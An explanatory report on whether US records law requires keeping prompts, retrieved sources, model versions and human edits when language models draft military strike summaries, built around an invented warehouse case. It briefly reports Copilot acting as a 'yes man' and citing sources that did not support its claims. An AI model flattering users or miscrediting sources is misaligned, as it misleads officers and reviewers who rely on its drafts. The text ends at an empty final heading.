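# Recording prompts, model versions and human edits in official military decision records

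## What a language model leaves behind when it drafts a military document

Before a commander approves a strike or commits a unit, staff officers write a document that gives the facts and recommends a course of action, and the commander signs it. The decision record is the official file that holds this document, shows the basis for the decision and names who approved it. For a planned strike, the file includes an electronic target folder. According to a task description on the DoD Cyber Exchange, a US Defense Department website, analysts build the folder from several kinds of intelligence, then present the target to other agencies for vetting and to the commander for approval. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), an older edition of the American rules for these folders, a command may give parts of the work to supporting organizations but remains responsible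 for whether the result meets the commander's requirements.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write some of this paperwork. The War Department (2025), as the Defense Department now calls itself, opened a platform named GenAI.mil to its whole workforce in December 2025, for sensitive but unclassified material. Use has grown quickly, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Some of the output is official, such as the reports described in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defense think tank MP-IDSA, reports that two US officers on exercises had language models search open sources and prepare intelligence reports. On classified networks, the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for targeting, has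 its own language-model tools, including one that works on documents users upload, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

When a language model drafts a military document, the signed version usually doesn't show the officer's prompt, the documents the software retrieved, which model wrote the text, or the edits people made before signing. Records law, defense guidance and the software's design determine whether anyone keeps this information, and therefore how much of the decision process a later reviewer can reconstruct.

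### How the software writes a draft

A language model has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature controls how random the pick is. If the model rates "probable" at 60 percent and "possible" at 30 percent as the next word in a sentence about a target, it will write "probable" almost every time at a temperature near zero, but at a higher temperature it will write "possible" in a fair share of runs.

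In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned Microsoft's Copilot about military uses and repeated some conversations on other days. The answers changed, sometimes for no visible reason and sometimes after a tiny change in wording, such as asking for two examples instead of one. Their Copilot ran on a model that is now several generations old, but chance is part of the design, so replay (running the same inputs through the same model again) may not produce the same draft.

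The model also keeps no memory of what it wrote. When a user sends a second message in a chat, as Johansson and Riihonen explain, the application resends the whole preceding conversation because the model starts from nothing each time. Users don't notice this, but it matters to reviewers because only what the surrounding software stored survives a session. An investigator who asks the model months later why it chose a word will get newly written text rather than a recollection.

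A language model cannot identify the sources of what it learned. Training turns documents into numerical weights, and *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, found that the weights do not link back to the documents. A user's question does not change the weights, so the model itself holds no trace of it.

Retrieval gives the model more reliable material to write from. The software first sends the user's request to a system that searches a chosen collection of documents and returns the best-matching passages. It then adds those passages to the request, and the model writes from the combined text. GenAI.mil's first model, Google's Gemini, came with this feature and with web search. Unlike the training data, these retrieved sources are easy to identify, as long as the software records them when it fetches them.

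### An invented case: the warehouse

In this invented case, an intelligence officer at a US headquarters needs a two-page summary supporting a strike on a warehouse, and opens a drafting tool that connects a language model to the headquarters' archive. The tool retrieves three reports. Two are recent and describe trucks arriving at night and guards at the gate. Only the third, which is eight years old, mentions weapons. The model calls the building a "probable" weapons store, and the officer changes "probable" to "confirmed." A lawyer adds a paragraph on why the strike would be lawful, and the commander signs.

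The tool's owner had shaped this summary before the officer typed a word, through the system prompt. This is a set of standing instructions that goes to the model with every request, and the user may never see it. It might fix the format, name the doctrine to follow, or list the headings that a target summary must have. In an experiment at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, two students wrote up a staff analysis in two hours using several model-based assistants, which they had loaded with orders and doctrine. A staff of 14 students needed about five hours. The machine-drafted briefing lacked some parts, including risk assessments. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) traces the omissions to gaps in the assistants' instructions, which a different language model had generated. If the warehouse summary has no section on the families living next door, only the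 system prompt can show whether the model was instructed to write one.

A tool's owner may be a military unit rather than a software company or a central office. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* reports that a warrant officer in the 82nd Airborne Division built tools inside Maven to pull together his battalion's personnel and equipment data. That work is far from targeting, but it means that a unit can write standing instructions itself, and the only copy of an earlier version may be in that unit's workspace.

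The next item is the prompt, the instruction that the officer types. In the warehouse case, the officer asked for a summary *supporting* a strike. A request for an assessment of the building might have retrieved the same three reports but produced a more doubtful text. Johansson and Riihonen called Copilot a "yes man" because it took long questioning to get an answer acknowledging that some proposed uses were unrealistic. Newer models may produce more objections, but a reviewer who reads one-sided prose still needs the prompt to tell whether the officer asked for it.

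The retrieved sources matter most here because the case for weapons depends entirely on an eight-year-old report. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's writing rules for US intelligence agencies, lists the age of information among the factors that affect a source's quality. A footnote in the signed summary could reveal the report's date, but it could also mislead, since Johansson and Riihonen found Copilot citing sources that did not contain the information it attributed to them. A reviewer therefore needs the passages that the software gave the model, and a saved copy of any web page, because the page may have changed since.

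Language models sometimes draft a document in more than one stage. In the staff college experiment, the assistant that compiled the final briefing had no access to the original orders and worked only from what the other assistants had written. A record of that last step alone would list machine-written text as the source, but not what that text was based on.

Drafting also leaves behind a model identifier, the exact name and version of the model. A note that "AI was used" doesn't identify the model on a platform that offers several. GenAI.mil now has Grok and ChatGPT beside Gemini, and users can get "a first, second and third opinion," according to the Air Force's Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. An officer could put the warehouse question to all three and keep the firmest answer, and the record of one session would not reveal the other two.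 The model behind a tool can also change. Anthropic's Claude ran Maven's language features when the Pentagon labeled the company a supply chain risk in 2026. The label required Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from their defense work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move away from it. After the order, CSIS still described Claude as Maven's model and did not yet know which company's model would replace it. Someone reading a Maven product from that year would need the identifier, and settings such as temperature, to know what wrote it.

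An edit history records what people changed between the model's draft and the signed text, with names and times. Here the officer changed "probable" to "confirmed." On the ODNI scale, "probable" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 percent, which leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that the warehouse is something else. The highest term on the scale is "nearly certain," 95 to 99 percent, and "confirmed" does not appear on it. The edit therefore presents a judgment as a fact, although the same rules require analysts to keep the two apart. Analysts must also explain how a major judgment differs from earlier published analysis, but the model's draft was never published, so that rule would not require the officer to explain the change.

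The lawyer's paragraph and the commander's signature complete the file. By then, at least three people and a language model have contributed to the text, but it reads as if one person wrote it.

### What a reviewer could ask of the file

A generation log keeps the prompts, retrieved sources, model identifier and settings, drafts and edit history in one place. An audit trail, by contrast, is a system's automatic record of who did what and when. It might show that an officer opened the drafting tool at 14:10 and exported a document at 14:32, without recording any of the text exchanged in between. A US agency has to keep any of this material only if it counts as a federal record, which is a separate legal question.

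Several kinds of reader may open the warehouse file later. The commander may want to know, before the next strike, how solid the staff's work is. If the strike kills civilians, a military investigator will reconstruct what the headquarters knew. Inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, may pull fifty such files and look for a pattern. Congress may also ask about the file. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what lawmakers should ask defense officials about AI in targeting, and ODNI already reviews finished intelligence products and prepares the findings for Congress. A court may need to know who wrote a disputed sentence. Historians may read the file decades later, when nobody is left to interview.

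| Question about the warehouse file | What the signed summary shows | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the claim about weapons come from? | A citation at best | Retrieved sources, with dates and the passages used |
| Did the officer ask for an assessment or for a case in favor? | Nothing | Prompt |
| Why is there no section on nearby civilians? | Only that it is missing | System prompt; drafts, in case someone deleted it |
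| Which model wrote the first version? | Nothing, or a general note that AI helped | Model identifier and settings |
| How sure was the first version? | Nothing | Draft containing "probable" |
| Who strengthened the claim, and when? | Only the word "confirmed" | Edit history |
| Who wrote the legal paragraph? | Perhaps a lawyer's initials | Edit history |
| What did the commander see? | The final text | Signed version, plus an audit trail of the files the commander opened |

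The signed summary records what the commander approved and on what stated grounds, which is enough for many purposes. It does not record what happened before the final version. A reader who has only the two signed pages would take "confirmed" as the finding of the intelligence, and would not know that the draft made a weaker claim or that the evidence of weapons was eight years old.

Even a full log is incomplete. It lists the sources the model retrieved but cannot prove which passage led it to write "probable." The edit history records which officer changed the word to "confirmed" and when, but not why. The officer may have been careless or wanted the strike. Or a drone crew may have telephoned ten minutes earlier to report rockets on the loading dock, in which case "confirmed" was the better word and the log makes a sound correction look like an exaggeration. The audit trail can also show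 that the commander opened the eight-year-old report, but not that the commander read it.

Staffs have always thrown away drafts, and nobody ever logged which filing cabinet an officer opened, but the officer who wrote the draft had also picked the reports and could say which ones and why. In the warehouse case, an investigator can still ask the officer about "confirmed" and the lawyer about the paragraph, at least while they remember. The reports, however, were picked by the software. The officer may never have opened the eight-year-old report, and probably never saw the system prompt. If the software discards those items, the investigator has no witness to ask about them.

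## The National Archives memo of August 2026

The Federal Records Act is the first law that determines whether a US headquarters has to keep anything from the warehouse drafting session beyond the signed summary. The act, a group of statutes whose core provisions date from 1943 and 1950, applies to the military as to any other federal agency. In August 2026 the National Archives and Records Administration, which oversees how agencies keep and destroy records, sent every agency a memo on how the act applies to AI. The memo is loose enough that an officer could follow it in good faith and delete the prompt, the draft and the edit history on the day the commander signs.

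### The test in the Federal Records Act

The act requires agencies to document their work and defines what counts as a record. Under section 3101 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, the head of each agency must "make and preserve" records that adequately document the agency's decisions and procedures, among other things. The records must also contain the information needed to protect the legal and financial rights of the government and of people directly affected by the agency's activities. A headquarters that wrote down nothing about why it struck a building would fail this duty even if it destroyed no records.

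Under the U.S. Code's *Definition of records* (section 3301), information in any format can be a record if an agency made or received it under federal law or in connection with public business. The agency must also have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation," as evidence of what the agency does and decides or because the data in it are useful. Duplicates that staff keep only for convenience don't count.

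The officer's prompt easily meets the first part, since writing a strike summary is public business. The second part is harder to apply because someone has to decide what is appropriate to preserve. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009) leaves this to "the judgment of the agency." Since 2014, however, the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, has had the power to make a binding decision for every agency.

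An agency can purge non-record material without asking anyone, but it can destroy a federal record only under a records schedule that the Archivist has approved.

### What the memo tells agencies

The National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* as memo AC 11.2026 on August 21, 2026. In a covering note of the same title, William Fischer (2026), the government's acting chief records officer, limited the guidance to the Federal Records Act. It sets no policy on privacy, security or e-discovery (the duty to hand over electronic evidence in a lawsuit), so an agency may still have to keep material for other reasons even if it could delete it under the memo.

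Under the memo, using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, but what people do with the material afterward can. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that is only on an outside company's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude. It has received the text once someone downloads it, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes.

The National Archives then lists six circumstances to consider: whether the agency used the material in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or must keep it for some other business or legal reason. It does not say how to weigh them or how many must apply.

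According to the memo, prompts are likely records if an agency system has captured and saved them and staff have either circulated them or used them officially for more than personal convenience. Outputs are likely records if the agency has saved them in its own system and used them for official business. Other likely records are AI meeting summaries that circulate among staff, copies of agency records used to train a model, and code or models that the agency wrote or paid for. Likely non-records include search results that nobody acted on, meeting notes for the user's own memory, and commercial software such as Gemini, unless the agency has significantly modified it.

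The National Archives discusses audit trails separately, using the term for a feature that logs the text of all of a user's queries and results, not just names and times. If an employee turns the feature on as a memory aid, and nobody else sees or relies on the log, it is probably a personal file. An agency may also log everything its employees do on their work devices, but keeping the log inside the AI system doesn't make it a federal record. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it and uses it in an investigation.

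Two scenarios show how the factors apply. In one, an employee starts researching a white paper by asking an AI platform questions, keeping the log on in case she needs it. She then changes the focus of the assignment and never uses, shares or files the answers, so they are likely non-records. In the other, a security office suspects an employee of misusing agency resources and uses that person's AI log for a certain period to investigate. The agency's file plan, its internal list of what goes in which file, requires such log reports to go in the case file, so the log becomes a federal record.

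Both cases are easy, and neither resembles a strike summary. The memo lists asking for the first draft of a document as a common AI use, but it has no scenario in which someone edits that draft and sends it up for signature.

### The warehouse file under the memo

| Item | Likely status under the memo | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Signed summary | Record | The commander relied on it |
| Officer's prompt | Record if an agency system saved it | The officer used it for official work |
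| System prompt | Record if the unit or its contractor wrote it; probably not if it came with a commercial product | Code written for an agency is a record; off-the-shelf software is not |
| Three retrieved reports | Originals are already records; the tool's copies are arguable | Depends on how staff used the copies |
| Model identifier and settings | Unclear | The memo has no entry for them |
| First draft, with "probable" | Arguable | An output used for official business, but also an uncirculated draft |
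| Officer's change to "confirmed" | Arguable | Nobody else saw the earlier word |
| Lawyer's paragraph | Record | It is part of the signed summary |
| Log of the session | Not a record yet | Nobody has captured it and used it |

The system prompt's place in the table depends on counting standing instructions in plain English as "code related to AI use," which a unit might dispute.

The first draft is the hardest item to classify because it fits both of the memo's lists. It is an output, and if the drafting tool saved it in a headquarters system, the officer plainly used it for official business. But the National Archives also treats uncirculated preliminary drafts as non-records, and the officer didn't show this one to anyone before changing it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an agency that can't make a clear determination must treat the material as a record. The memo refers agencies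 to the section containing this rule but doesn't state it, so readers who don't look it up will miss the only sentence that favors keeping the draft.

The originals of the three reports will stay in the archive whatever happens to the drafting session, but the evidence that the software chose these three could be lost. According to *Understanding working files and copies as records* (2025), a National Archives blog post for agency staff, copies count as records when staff use them to conduct business, which surely includes supporting a strike. The warehouse tool's search, which led to a strike, also has a useful parallel in the memo. An agency may decide that staff who answer Freedom of Information Act requests must file the prompts they used to search for documents, because an official may later have to describe that search in a formal declaration.

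Suppose the strike kills civilians and an investigator asks for the session log three months later. Under the memo, the investigation would make the log a federal record. Until then, the log was non-record material, which the regulations tell agencies to purge once they no longer need it for reference. The headquarters may therefore have properly deleted it a month before the investigation began.

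### Destroying a record once the summary exists

Agencies need to keep some federal records only briefly. The memo refers them to two items in General Records Schedule 5.2, which applies across the government. Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency generally needs for less than 180 days and can destroy when the need ends. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which staff use to create a later record.

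The memo describes item 020 as letting an agency destroy an intermediary record, meaning one used to create a later record, once the later record exists. On this reading, the warehouse prompt and first draft are clear examples. The officer used both to create the summary, which now exists, so the headquarters may delete them even if they were federal records.

The National Archives' *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) allows agencies to destroy fewer records than the memo's summary suggests. Under the schedule, an intermediary record must exist for the "sole purpose" of creating a later one. The agency must also not need it to meet a legal or financial duty, to start, continue or assess a decision, or to show how a decision was made. Item 010 has the same condition about decision-making, and the memo omits that condition from both summaries. The memo also omits half of the timing rule for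 intermediary records, which agencies must keep until the final record exists or until they have no more business use for the earlier one, whichever is later. The missing conditions still apply because the authority to destroy a record comes from the schedule, but a busy records clerk may well read only the memo.

When the conditions are restored, whether item 020 covers a prompt or draft depends on its contents. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) classifies database queries that fed a later report as intermediary. It treats drafts without substantial changes or annotations the same way, provided the agency doesn't need them to document its business. Item 020 does not cover early versions with comments or annotations "demonstrating decision making" that the final record does not capture.

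If an officer asks a model to turn three supply reports into two pages and then fixes the typos, the prompt and draft can lawfully be deleted as soon as the final version exists. There is a stronger case for keeping the warehouse draft. Its "probable" became "confirmed" in the signed version with no record of the change, so the draft is the only evidence of the weaker judgment, and the summary was the basis for the decision. A headquarters lawyer could argue that the draft is no evidence of how the commander decided, because the commander never saw it. That reading is possible but narrow. The case for keeping the prompt is less clear. A neutral request would add little to the file, but this officer asked for a summary *supporting* a strike, and the final text doesn't show that.

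A prompt and a first draft can be federal records and still be lawfully destroyed within minutes. For the warehouse, the better reading of the schedule requires keeping the draft and probably the prompt, though someone who read only the memo would conclude the opposite.

### Edits before and after the draft circulates

The regulations also cover drafts in general. Under section 1222.12(c), a working file such as a preliminary draft or rough notes is a record that the agency must maintain if it meets two conditions. The author must have circulated it or made it available to other employees for an official purpose such as comment or approval, and it must contain unique information, "such as substantive annotations or comments," that helps explain how the agency reached or carried out its basic decisions.

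The officer sent the lawyer a draft for comment, so the draft meets the first condition. It may contain nothing unique, though, because the lawyer's new paragraph went into the signed summary. If the lawyer had also written in the margin, "This source is eight years old. Are we sure?", and the officer had deleted the comment before sending the summary on, the copy with the comment would meet both conditions and the headquarters would have to keep it.

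The rule doesn't cover the officer's change from "probable" to "confirmed" because it happened before a second person saw the text, yet that edit mattered more than anything the lawyer wrote. The circulation condition made sense when people wrote their own first drafts, since an uncirculated draft recorded only one person's half-formed thoughts. Here software wrote the first draft, and the officer's edit was the first human judgment on it. Most agencies would treat the officer as the author because the regulation refers to agency personnel making records, although one could argue that the model is the "creator" and the officer is therefore the first employee to receive the draft.

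The answer could depend on a software setting, because the rule covers drafts "made available" to other employees as well as those sent to them. If the tool stores drafts in a shared workspace so that colleagues can comment on them, the "probable" version may count as available as soon as it appears, whereas in a private workspace it wouldn't. Whoever configured the tool may have chosen the setting without thinking about records.

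### What two email cases add

Courts dealt with a similar problem when offices moved from paper to email. In the 1980s, White House and National Security Council staff had early email systems and were instructed to print any message that counted as a record. The printouts showed only what was on the screen. A message sent to a distribution list might show "List A" instead of the recipients' names, and the printout would not show when a recipient had opened it. On the last day of Ronald Reagan's presidency in January 1989, researchers and nonprofit groups sued to save the electronic versions.

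The D.C. Circuit ruled against the government in *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1993), holding that a printout is a copy only if it includes all the significant material in the electronic record. Otherwise the two are "kissing cousins," and the electronic version remains a federal record. The court accepted that agencies have some discretion over individual documents, but held that an agency could not declare seven years of substantive email unfit for preservation or automatically cut the same part off every message. The government had objected that letters and phone calls don't always record such information either. The court found this irrelevant because the information was already in the system and the agencies had taken no steps to keep it.

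The model identifier is the nearest equivalent in the warehouse file to a missing "from" line. If the drafting tool stores the model's name and version but the officer exports only the text to the headquarters' files, the result closely resembles a White House printout. The regulations also require agencies to preserve electronic records "with appropriate metadata," meaning data about the record, which could reasonably include the model version. But *Armstrong* protects the context of something that is already a record, so the argument works only if the draft is one. The signed summary is a new document, not a defective copy of the draft. The court also said that it was adding no duty to create new documents, so the ruling gives nobody a right to a model version that the software never stored.

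*Armstrong* applies less directly to the prompt, which is a separate text written before the draft. But in a footnote, the D.C. Circuit reasoned that the agencies would have had to keep the distribution lists even if they were separate documents, because the National Archives' own handbook recognized that routing slips and similar papers can become records when "they clarify the matter being documented." A prompt asking for a case in favor of a strike does much to clarify the resulting draft, so it could be a record on the same reasoning.

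The agencies won the next case. In 1995 the Archivist issued a schedule under which agencies would delete emails and word-processing files from personal computers after copying them to a recordkeeping system, which could be on paper. The advocacy group Public Citizen sued and won in the trial court, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the schedule on appeal in *Public Citizen v. John Carlin, Archivist of the United States* (Ginsburg, 1999). In March 2000, Carlin announced that the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case (*Statement by John W. Carlin, Archivist of the United States*, 2000).

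The decision favors agencies that want to delete records, but its reasoning offers less support for deleting AI drafts. Ginsburg accepted disposal because the agency had already made a copy, which left "no risk that information will be lost to future users." For email, the copy had to include the names of the sender and recipients and the date. Public Citizen pointed out that word-processing files can contain hidden comments that don't print. The Archivist's lawyer replied that if such comments were part of the record, the agency had to preserve them before deleting the original, and the court accepted that assurance.

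Tracked changes are much like those hidden comments. If the officer and the lawyer worked in a single file that the headquarters treats as a record, *Carlin* suggests that the edit history has to be kept with it and that a clean printout isn't enough. Item 020 differs because it lets an agency destroy an earlier document once a *different* one exists. The summary doesn't reproduce the draft, so *Carlin*'s main reason for allowing disposal doesn't apply. Instead, Item 020 protects the information by requiring that the earlier document not be needed as evidence of decision-making, a condition the memo's summary omits.

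*Carlin* also protects the Archivist less than it once did. The court deferred to the Archivist's reading of the act under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The decision left earlier holdings in place, but judges asked to review the AI memo would interpret the act for themselves.

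### The argument over restraint

The best reason for the memo's restraint is the volume of material AI use creates. The FedScoop article *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* quotes an official's figure of more than 3.4 million AI users across the government in May 2026. If each entered ten prompts a day, they would create 34 million items a day, most of them worthless by evening. If all of these were federal records, agencies would need an approved schedule for every kind, and staff would have to search through them all to find anything important. The act calls for "economical and efficient" records management. Ginsburg noted that when Congress wrote the disposal rules in 1945, it worried mainly about agencies keeping too much. Even the judges in *Armstrong* said that agencies needn't save "every scrap of paper."

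There is also a case for letting officers think in private. An officer may ask a model to explain a weapon they should already know about, or try out an argument and drop it. On paper, these would be scratch notes, which people don't file. If every question were filed, some officers would stop asking, and others would ask on their own phones, where headquarters would have no log. Agencies also differ, and the memo lets each require more, as the Army does for its own staff.

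Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies which fail to create records of their AI interactions effectively shield their decisions from oversight. The memo makes this too easy, because a prompt becomes a likely record only if an agency system has captured it, and the agency controls what its systems capture. The agency also has the "principal responsibility" for deciding what counts as a record, although the Archivist could make a binding decision. The *Armstrong* judges quoted an earlier ruling that agencies left to themselves have "a built-in incentive to dispose of records" about their mistakes, and a strike on the wrong building is such a mistake.

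The scratch-pad comparison also fails in the warehouse example, where the model's wording and the tool's choice of reports reached the commander. A duty to treat prompts as records need not mean keeping them all for years. The UNC School of Government's *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Public Records Act* advises that in North Carolina, records of prompts fall under the state's retention rules, so officials can generally destroy them only as a schedule allows. A schedule can set a short period for trivial prompts and a long one for serious decisions, but it does not determine whether the public may read them.

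Very few of those 3.4 million users draft target summaries, so the volume argument, though strong against keeping everything, is weak against keeping strike files. The National Archives could have singled out decisions to use force, or at least repeated the schedule's condition about evidence of decision-making. A headquarters can still require preservation through its own file plan, as the agency did in the memo's investigation scenario by putting the log in the case file. If the headquarters' plan required the generation log to go in the target folder, the warehouse prompt would be a preserved record from the day of the strike, well before anyone thought to investigate.

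## The Army's instruction to keep prompts and outputs

A year before the National Archives issued its memo, the US Army told the owners of its AI systems to keep prompts. The instruction is in the Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025), a memo numbered CIO-081 and dated August 26, 2025. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed it, and the Army posted it on its publications website, as Edwards reported in *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (2025).

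If an Army headquarters had written the warehouse summary with an Army tool, CIO-081 would have required it to keep the officer's prompt and the draft containing "probable" after the commander signed. But CIO-081 doesn't bind the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run American operations around the world and approve many of the strikes.

### Six duties for the software's owner

Under CIO-081, system and application owners must identify, secure and retain "all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content," as official records. They must also capture "input, output, iteration, interaction, feedback, and adaptation," terms that the memo doesn't define. It then gives owners six duties:

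1. Assess what people use the AI for, and how widely, to work out the effect on recordkeeping.
2. Set up a way to mark and save prompts and outputs that may turn out to be records.
3. Decide which parts of each exchange are official records, given what they contain, how they arose and what they were for.
4. Check the captured material against records policies and retention schedules.
5. Write down how and why they classified prompts and content as records.
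6. Work with records staff to comply with the law and Army rules.

In the warehouse case, the prompt is an input and the first draft is an output. The system prompt and the passages from the three retrieved reports probably count as inputs too, since the software adds them to the request. The model identifier is harder to classify, but the memo also requires traceability, and nobody can trace a text to its model without the identifier. Whether the owner must capture the change from "probable" to "confirmed" depends on where the officer made it. An edit made inside the drafting tool is part of the interaction. If the officer first exported the draft to a word processor, the AI system has no edit to capture.

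These duties fall on whoever runs the software, whereas the National Archives' test depends heavily on what the user does with the text. Giving the duties to the owner is sensible because an officer preparing a strike has little time for filing and may want an awkward first draft to disappear, while an owner can set the tool to save everything by default. But the owner isn't always a central office. CIO-081 also covers "low-code/no-code platforms," on which people build applications with little or no programming, so the warrant officer in the 82nd Airborne who built tools inside Maven may have been an application owner with all six duties.

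### Everything, or only what qualifies?

The instruction to retain every interaction as an official record is hard to reconcile with the owners' duty to identify which parts qualify, because if every prompt is a record, there is nothing to identify. The memo's paragraph on the Freedom of Information Act also implies that only some prompts are records.

The most workable reading of the Army's memo is that owners save everything first and sort it afterward, deleting only what they have found not to be a record or what a schedule lets them destroy. This reading treats "official records" in the opening instruction as loose drafting, but it gives every paragraph a purpose. If the owner had followed the memo this way, the investigator who asks for the warehouse log three months after the strike would find either the prompt or the owner's written criteria for discarding it. Under the National Archives'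 memo, the headquarters could have deleted the log without explanation.

CIO-081 sets no deadline for classifying prompts and outputs and no retention period of its own. Owners have to look up the period in the records schedules, including the government-wide schedule for intermediary records. If a routine prompt meets the conditions of that government-wide schedule, its owner could save it, classify it the next day and lawfully delete it the day after.

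The memo also leaves owners to decide how to sort prompts and outputs. Nobody can read every exchange on a large platform, so an owner would probably sort by office or type of task, with target summaries in one group and travel paperwork in another. For strike files, a crude rule like this could work better than judging each prompt separately, because an important prompt can look harmless. The word "supporting" in the officer's request, for example, might later help explain why the summary was so one-sided.

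Another paragraph instructs personnel to minimize data collection. This is in some tension with the order to capture everything, but officers can leave unnecessary personal details out of their prompts while the owner saves every prompt they write.

### When the Army and the National Archives differ

The Army's stricter rule governs what to keep on an Army system. The National Archives leaves that decision mainly to each agency, and an agency that decides it needs AI material for legal or business reasons should treat that material as a federal record. The Army in effect made that decision in advance for its own systems when it issued CIO-081. The National Archives still controls destruction, so no Army memo can authorize an owner to delete a record that an approved schedule protects.

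Following the Army's rule also changes whether a prompt counts as a record under the National Archives' test, which depends on capture and official use. CIO-081 requires the prompt to be captured, and the officer used the warehouse prompt to prepare a strike, so that prompt is likely a record. Ramzanali and Mullins criticized a loophole that lets people avoid creating records by not capturing prompts, but an Army owner who follows CIO-081 can't use it.

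An Army lawyer could still argue that "official records" means only what federal law already treats as records. CIO-081's stated purpose is to emphasize compliance with existing rules, and the National Archives has since explained how it interprets that law. The argument is reasonable when applied to which prompts an owner must classify as records, but it is much weaker against the duty to capture prompts, which covers "all aspects of the AI interaction" before anyone classifies them.

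CIO-081 remains in effect until the Army supersedes or rescinds it, and the chief information officer's staff must review it by October 1 each year. The 2026 review was due about six weeks after the National Archives issued its memo, so it was a natural time to resolve the difference between the two documents. Unless that review led to a replacement, Army owners must still capture all prompts and outputs.

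### Who has to follow the memo

CIO-081 applies to Army headquarters, Army commands, the Army National Guard and Reserve, and the Army component of each combatant command. Its distribution list includes US Army Central, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East, but not US Central Command, the joint headquarters above it.

However, the most detailed duties fall on the system's owner, and people often use systems that another organization owns. The Army opened its own chatbot platform, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office later endorsed it for joint headquarters worldwide. When a joint headquarters uses the Workspace, the system's Army owner must keep the prompts. An Army officer on GenAI.mil, by contrast, is using a department-wide platform that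 the Army doesn't own.

| Who drafts, and on which system | Must the system's owner keep the prompt under CIO-081? |
|---|---|
| US Army Central, on the Army's Workspace | Yes |
| US Army Central, on GenAI.mil | No, though the officer must still follow records rules |
| US Central Command headquarters, on the Army's Workspace | Yes, because the Army owns the system |
| US Central Command headquarters, on GenAI.mil | No |

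A real strike summary would normally be classified and belong on another network, but the same question of who owns the software would arise there.

### The rules for combatant commands

The Department of Defense's *DoD Records Management Program* (Instruction 5015.02, 2015) makes combatant commanders responsible for operational records. It defines these as records and information that staff create or receive while planning or carrying out campaigns and contingency operations in a command's area. Its examples include orders, situation reports and intelligence summaries, so a summary supporting a strike in such an operation is an operational record. The commander may assign the recordkeeping to a subordinate unit, including an Army component, but must document who is accountable for the records during planning and throughout the operation.

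The instruction has no separate rule for drafts and was last amended in 2017, years before ChatGPT. It defines records fairly broadly, though. It repeats the test in the Federal Records Act and adds that defense records include "operational logistics, analysis, support, and other materials" from training, contingency and wartime operations. A first draft that weighs the evidence about a warehouse is arguably such analysis. An electronic record also includes whatever metadata the agency decides it needs, so the department could require the model identifier without changing the instruction. But the department lets each component destroy non-record material at its discretion once the business need ends, so a component could destroy an uncirculated draft if it considered the draft non-record material.

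A record "whose creation is solely required through a Service regulation" is not an operational record. The better reading is that this exclusion doesn't cover a prompt that an officer in an Army component writes to plan a strike in a joint operation, because the officer created the prompt for planning and CIO-081 only required the owner to save it. However, if an Army tool saves a log only because CIO-081 requires it, a combatant command could say that the log is the Army's responsibility. A commander could avoid this dispute by assigning responsibility for the log when the operation begins.

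Combatant command headquarters also follow the Joint Staff's records manual, CJCSM 5760.01. The 2011 edition of its volume on retention periods, filed with the Joint Staff's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2010), covers these headquarters and joint task forces but generally excludes the single-service components under them. It sorts most records into four groups by how long they must be kept: six months, three years, seven to ten years, and permanently. Operation plans and crisis-action files are permanent. Permanent files go through a declassification review, and the National Archives takes legal custody of them 25 years after the command closes them.

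A warehouse summary in a crisis-action file would therefore survive for historians, but the prompt wouldn't automatically be kept with it. The manual's index puts metadata in a three-year group for information technology. If a command filed the model identifier there, it could lose the name of the model that drafted a permanent record. Email, by contrast, is kept for a period that depends on its subject. The National Archives similarly schedules AI outputs according to the kind of document they are. Applying the same principle to prompts would keep the warehouse request as long as the summary it produced, but neither the manual nor the National Archives' memo does this.

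The manual's schedule doesn't cover electronic information systems, because their inputs, outputs and stored data may need different retention periods. Each system needs its own retention request, which the National Archives must approve. A combatant command that bought a drafting tool could request a long period for prompts and drafts in target work and a short one for everything else. The command would then have much of what CIO-081 gives the Army, without waiting for a new department-wide policy.

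Both sets of rules are old but not obsolete. In March 2021 the National Archives listed every item in the joint schedule as active, although three applied only to records from before 2017. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list a newer edition, dated June 2024, of the manual's other volume, which covers procedures.

### What the software keeps in practice

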